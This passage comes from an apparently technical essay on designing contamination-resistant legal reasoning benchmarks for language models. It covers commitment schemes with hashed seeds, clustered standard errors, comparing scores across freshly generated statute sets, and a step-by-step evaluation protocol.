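The format also does not rule out deliberate training. A developer could use the published states to calculate how likely the original model is to give the published answer, then adjust the model's weights to make that answer more likely, without seeing the question. The proposal therefore protects better against accidental contamination than against cheating.

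Storage is a smaller problem. The states for 100,000 tokens take up about 50 GB for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so a test with 1,000 statutes of 2,000 tokens each would need about 1,000 GB. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression can reduce this to 350 MB per 100,000 tokens, or 7 GB for the whole test, by keeping only 0.7% of the states. They report that this has little effect on performance in general, but it may do more harm with statutes, because losing a word like "unless" would change the rule the model applies.

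Finally, different models use different internal states, so an evaluator has to translate between them. Al-Lawati and colleagues would encode the test with one or more widely used models and calculate a conversion to each model under test. Their evidence comes mostly from related techniques, such as joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Any loss in translation would lower a model's score, and an evaluator could mistake this for poor reasoning. The conversion also requires access to the model's weights, so only the developers could do it for closed models.

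### Committing to a test and revealing it later

A tester can use a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, to keep statutes secret during a test and still let everyone check them afterwards. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties a commitment needs: it must reveal nothing about its contents (hiding), and it must be impossible to open it to show different contents (binding).

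For generated statutes, the procedure would be:

1. Finish the generator, including its templates, solver, prompts and grading program, and record the software versions it needs.
2. Choose a secret random seed of 32 bytes.
3. Combine the seed and the generator in one file, calculate the file's SHA-256 hash, and publish the hash with a reliable timestamp.
4. Generate the statutes, run the models on them, and keep all the answers.
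5. Publish the file and the models' answers.

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any file into a 64-character code. Anyone can recalculate the code from the published file, run the generator with the seed, and get the same statutes and correct answers. If the tester had changed a tax rate from 28% to 24% after seeing the results, the code would no longer match.

The seed has to be long. If the generator is already public and the seed is a number below one million, a developer could try every seed, compare the hashes, and recover the whole test within minutes or hours. A 32-byte seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to try.

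*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, already uses much of this procedure. One published hash fixes the numbers in its 1,200 test items, and others fix the wording and the grading program. The evaluation platform generates the items from a secret 32-byte key. If the items leak, a new key produces a new set.

The hash proves that the tester fixed the test before the timestamp, but not that the test is good, a limit that *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) also notes for sealed forecasts. If a template misstates an exception, the error will still be there when the tester releases the file. Outsiders can then find it and recalculate the scores, which they cannot do with a permanently private set.

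The basic procedure also lets a tester select a favorable test. A tester could generate 1,000 versions of a 100-question test, run two equally good models on all of them, and commit to the version that most favors one model. If both models have a true accuracy of 80%, that version would show a lead of about 18 points. Committing to several files and opening only one would have a similar effect. *Sealed bets* addresses this second problem by declaring every withdrawn list and leaving its timestamp in place.

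A better solution is to let a later public random number determine part of the seed. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes this practice in audits, which can use a public service that issues random values at set times. The tester would commit to the generator and a secret key, and name in advance which future value, R, the test will use. After the service announces R, the seed is

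seed = SHA-256(key followed by R)

The tester cannot choose R, and nobody else can calculate the seed without the key. The statutes in the test did not exist before R was announced, so even a dishonest tester could not have leaked them earlier. A model whose weights were final by then cannot have trained on them.

Anyone can confirm that an open model existed before R if its weights were already public. For a closed model, the developer has to show that the model under test is the one that existed before R. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes that developers commit to fixed versions of their models before an evaluator reveals any problems. A version name may not be enough, since Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making most of its errors on the spacecraft statute within weeks, without an announced change. A developer could publish a hash of the weights, but outsiders would still need a way to verify that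 the servers were running those weights.

The statutes may still be of a familiar type. Releasing the generator also lets anyone train on its output before the next test. A tester who wants to reuse the generator can keep it private and release only the statutes and answers. Outsiders could then check the drafting of each statute, but not whether the generator produced it from the seed.

The tester can also reveal a sample and keep the rest for later. This requires a separate hash for each statute together with its questions and answers. Each hash includes its own random value so that nobody can guess the contents. Auditors then choose which statutes the tester must reveal. *TRUCE* uses a similar method to check the quality of private tests. Every check uses up part of the set, because the revealed statutes are no longer secret.

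## How can scores on different fresh statutes be compared?

If every evaluation uses newly generated statutes, models cannot have memorized the answers, but their scores become hard to compare over time. Suppose a model scores 84% in March and its successor scores 80% on a new set in September. The successor may be worse at reading statutes, or the September statutes may be harder. The gap may also be due to chance, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing test scores, points out that the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

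### Questions about the same statute

A generator can produce extra questions with very little effort, but 20 questions about one statute measure a model's ability less precisely than one question about each of 20 statutes. Suppose the "rolang" statute contains the exception for portles with high incomes, and a model misreads it. The model will probably get most of the questions that depend on the exception wrong.

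Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of each household. They measure it with the design effect, which is the actual variance of an average divided by the variance it would have if all the answers were independent. When every statute has the same number of questions, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives this approximation:

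design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per statute, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between statutes. If ρ is 0, the questions are effectively independent. If ρ is 1, the model gets all or none of the questions right under each statute, so each statute counts as a single question.

A test with 1,000 questions, 20 under each of 50 statutes, and a ρ of 0.2 would have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The questions would therefore carry as much information as 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208, independent ones. If a model got 80% right, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 208), or 2.8 percentage points. A tester who treated all 1,000 questions as independent would calculate 1.3 points.

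The table shows the effect of spreading the questions over more statutes, and of asking more questions about the same 50.

| Statutes | Questions per statute | Total questions | Equivalent independent questions | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 833 | 1.4 points |
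| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 240 | 2.6 points |

Spreading the same number of questions over 200 statutes instead of 50 cuts the standard error by more than a third. Asking five times as many questions about the original 50 barely reduces it, because 50 statutes can never provide more information than 50 / 0.2, or 250, independent questions.

The value of 0.2 is only an example, and nobody appears to have published ρ for invented statutes. In other tests it varies widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and had a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and an average ρ of about 0.90. At 75% accuracy, its 95% interval is ±7.5 points, compared with ±1.2 if the questions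 were independent, which is too wide to separate the three leading models. Generated statutes could have a similarly high ρ if the questions about each one differ only in the person's name.

A tester can also calculate the standard error directly from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that corrects the ordinary standard error, SE, for clusters of related questions:

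clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions about the same statute, and s̄ is the model's average score. The sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. A pair increases the standard error if the model got both questions right or both wrong, and reduces it if the model got only one right. When Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models, it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but increased it by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

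The statute may be too small a unit for this correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates, which makes responses to prompts from the same template correlated. The 2023 statutes with a width and depth of two all share one structure, so even a thousand of them count as one cluster if a tester wants to draw conclusions about other structures.

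### How much scores vary between draws

The best evidence on this question comes from school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates, generated 50 sets containing one new version of each problem, and tested 25 models. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores across the sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Because only the names and numbers had changed, Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

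The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that chance would produce at least this much variation. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points between sets. If each answer had independently had a 79.1% chance of being correct, the standard deviation would have been 4.1 points. The best and worst of 50 sets are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so even with the observed 3.0 points we should expect a gap of about 13 points.

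The scores probably varied less than independent trials would, because every set used the same 100 templates and therefore had the same mix of easy and hard problems. Even so, the difference between scores on two of these sets has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so an unchanged model like Gemma2-9B could easily gain or lose 4 points between March and September.

New templates add more uncertainty. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) adapted the 100 templates to 15 languages and generated 20 problems from each. Differences between templates accounted for 93% of the variance in a model's average score. Going from 10 to 20 problems per template reduced the standard error by only 3%. A single score had a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving that would take about 400 templates. Legal benchmarks may therefore gain more precision from new templates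 than from more statutes generated with the old ones.

A new draw can also be harder on average. Most models did worse on the generated problems than on the 100 originals, and Mirzadeh and colleagues thought contamination might be the reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez retested 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the generated problems contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

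One template drew a total of between 100 and 500 toys, while the original problem involved 62. ICLR Blogposts' analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini had an 82.1% chance of getting all three arithmetic steps right with the template's numbers and an 86.6% chance with smaller ones.

Some of the fall may still be real, since 100 original problems are too few to detect small changes reliably. In the much larger experiment by Enevoldsen and colleagues, open models did worse on generated problems, by the equivalent of a fall from 80% to about 75%. As with SARA+, this fall does not by itself show contamination.

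### Keeping the difficulty steady

A tester can fix the mix of statutes and questions in advance by specifying how many statutes have each depth and width, how many contain exceptions, and how many questions require arithmetic. Otherwise a change in the mix can look like a change in the model. For example, GPT-3 scored 78% on two-level statutes with a width of two and 70% on those with a width of three. If the narrower statutes made up 80% of one draw and 20% of the next, and the wider ones made up the rest, its score would fall from 76.4% to 71.6%.

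Scores also depend on the balance of answers. Nearly all the errors Blair-Stanek and colleagues recorded were on questions whose answer was "no", so increasing the share of those questions from 50% to 60% would lower GPT-3's score on the smallest statutes from 78% to about 74%.

A fixed mix controls only the features someone thought to list. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep their numbers close to the originals, but they still came out larger. Developers can also learn what to train on from a mix that never changes, so the tester should include some held-out structures and report scores on them separately.

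#### Running all models on the same draw

If all the models take the same draw, an unusually hard set of statutes affects every one of them. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is then

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same statutes. If each model has a standard error of 2.8 points, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points on separate draws. On a shared draw with an r of 0.5, it is 2.8 points. Miller calls this a "free" reduction, because it requires no extra questions.

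A small set of shared questions can be enough to rank models of very different strength. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that 10 templates gave almost the same ranking of their models as all 100. But those models ranged from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters, which made many of them easy to tell apart.

A shared draw may no longer be fresh when a new model is released, because the tester may already have published the statutes or sent them to the servers of that model's developer. A model's lead on one draw may also disappear on the next if the first draw happened to suit it.

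#### Rerunning older models

The tester can run the March model again on the September statutes. If its score falls from 84% to 80%, the successor is probably no worse. This is the simplest check, but developers retire commercial models, and a model can change while its name stays the same.

Open models are safer for this purpose because the tester can keep a copy of the weights. Suppose three open models averaged 70% in March and 66% in September. Adding those 4 points to the successor's 80% gives 84%, the same as its predecessor's score. The adjustment has its own standard error, which the tester must include in the final interval.

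Adding points also works badly near the top of the scale. A model that scored 95% in September would rise to 99%, although the harder statutes probably lowered its score by much less than 4 points. Adjusting the odds of a correct answer instead would give about 96%. Either way, the tester has to assume that the new statutes are harder for strong models in the same way as for weak ones. That assumption becomes less plausible as the old models fall further behind the new ones.

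*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of using an old model to compare sets of test problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also tested problems with an irrelevant statement added, which lowered GPT-4o's score from 95% to 63%. They did not release those problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for the March 2026 rerun. The score of a 2024 version of GPT-4o fell by almost the same amount on the new problems, which suggests that they were similar to the old ones.

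But when another model checked the added statements, it judged only 117 of 945 to be irrelevant. On those 117 problems, none of the three models tested dropped by more than 2 points. Running an old model on two tests can show that they are about equally hard, but both may still have the same flaw.

#### Secret linking statutes

A tester can include some of the same secret statutes in every draw, as examination boards repeat some questions from year to year. Suppose the September model scores 6 points higher than the March model on these linking statutes, but only 2 points higher on the rest of its test. The rest of the September test was probably about 4 points harder than the rest of the March test. This method works even if the March model no longer exists.

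The linking set has to be fairly large. With a ρ of 0.2 and 80% accuracy, 400 questions about 20 statutes give a standard error of 4.4 points, which is too large to confirm a 4-point difference. Spreading the 400 questions over 80 statutes reduces it to 2.7 points.

Each use also exposes the linking statutes to the developers of commercial models. If a newer model has trained on them, it will do better on them than on the rest of the test. The tester will then overestimate the difficulty of the new draw and inflate the model's score when adjusting for it. Older open models provide a check, because the tester can run them without sending the questions to anyone. If these models score equally well on both draws but results on the linking statutes suggest that the second was harder, a leak is a likely explanation.

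### A protocol for legal evaluators

An evaluator could combine these methods as follows:

1. Fix the generator, templates, prompts and grading program, and write down the mix of statutes.
2. Run a pilot on separate statutes to estimate ρ, then choose the size of the test. If ρ is 0.2, about 360 statutes with five questions each give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between separate draws, at around 80% accuracy. If ρ is 0.9, this takes about 920 statutes.
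3. Commit to the generator and a secret key, and derive the seed from a later public random number.
4. Generate the statutes. Compare them with the previous draw on text length, size of numbers and balance of answers, and have a lawyer check a sample. Correct or discard faulty statutes before any model takes the test, using rules set in advance.
5. Mix in the linking statutes. These need a separate seed, because anyone who had the main one could regenerate them.
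6. Run the current models and the older open models within a few days, using the same prompts. Asking each question several times reduces the effect of random word choice. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it.
7. Calculate standard errors by statute, or by template if the conclusions are meant to extend to new templates. Compare models using their differences on the same statutes.
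8. Publish the scores. Once the next draw is ready, publish the retired statutes with their answers, key, seed and the models' replies. Keep the linking statutes secret and replace a few each time.

Many published tests leave out even the basic statistics. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A report on a generated legal test should state:

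- the version of the generator and the mix of statutes
- the number of statutes, templates and questions, and the estimate of ρ
- the published commitment and, once the set is retired, the seeds
- each model's exact version, its training cut-off if known, and the dates of testing
- a 95% interval for every score and for every difference between models, with the method used to calculate it
- the results of the older models and the linking statutes, and any adjustment based on them

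For example, an evaluator might report that a model correctly answered 82% of the questions on 200 statutes, with five questions per statute, a ρ of 0.2, and a 95% interval from 78.8% to 85.2%. If the report gave only the 82% and the total of 1,000 questions, a reader would probably calculate an interval of 79.6% to 84.4%, which is too narrow.
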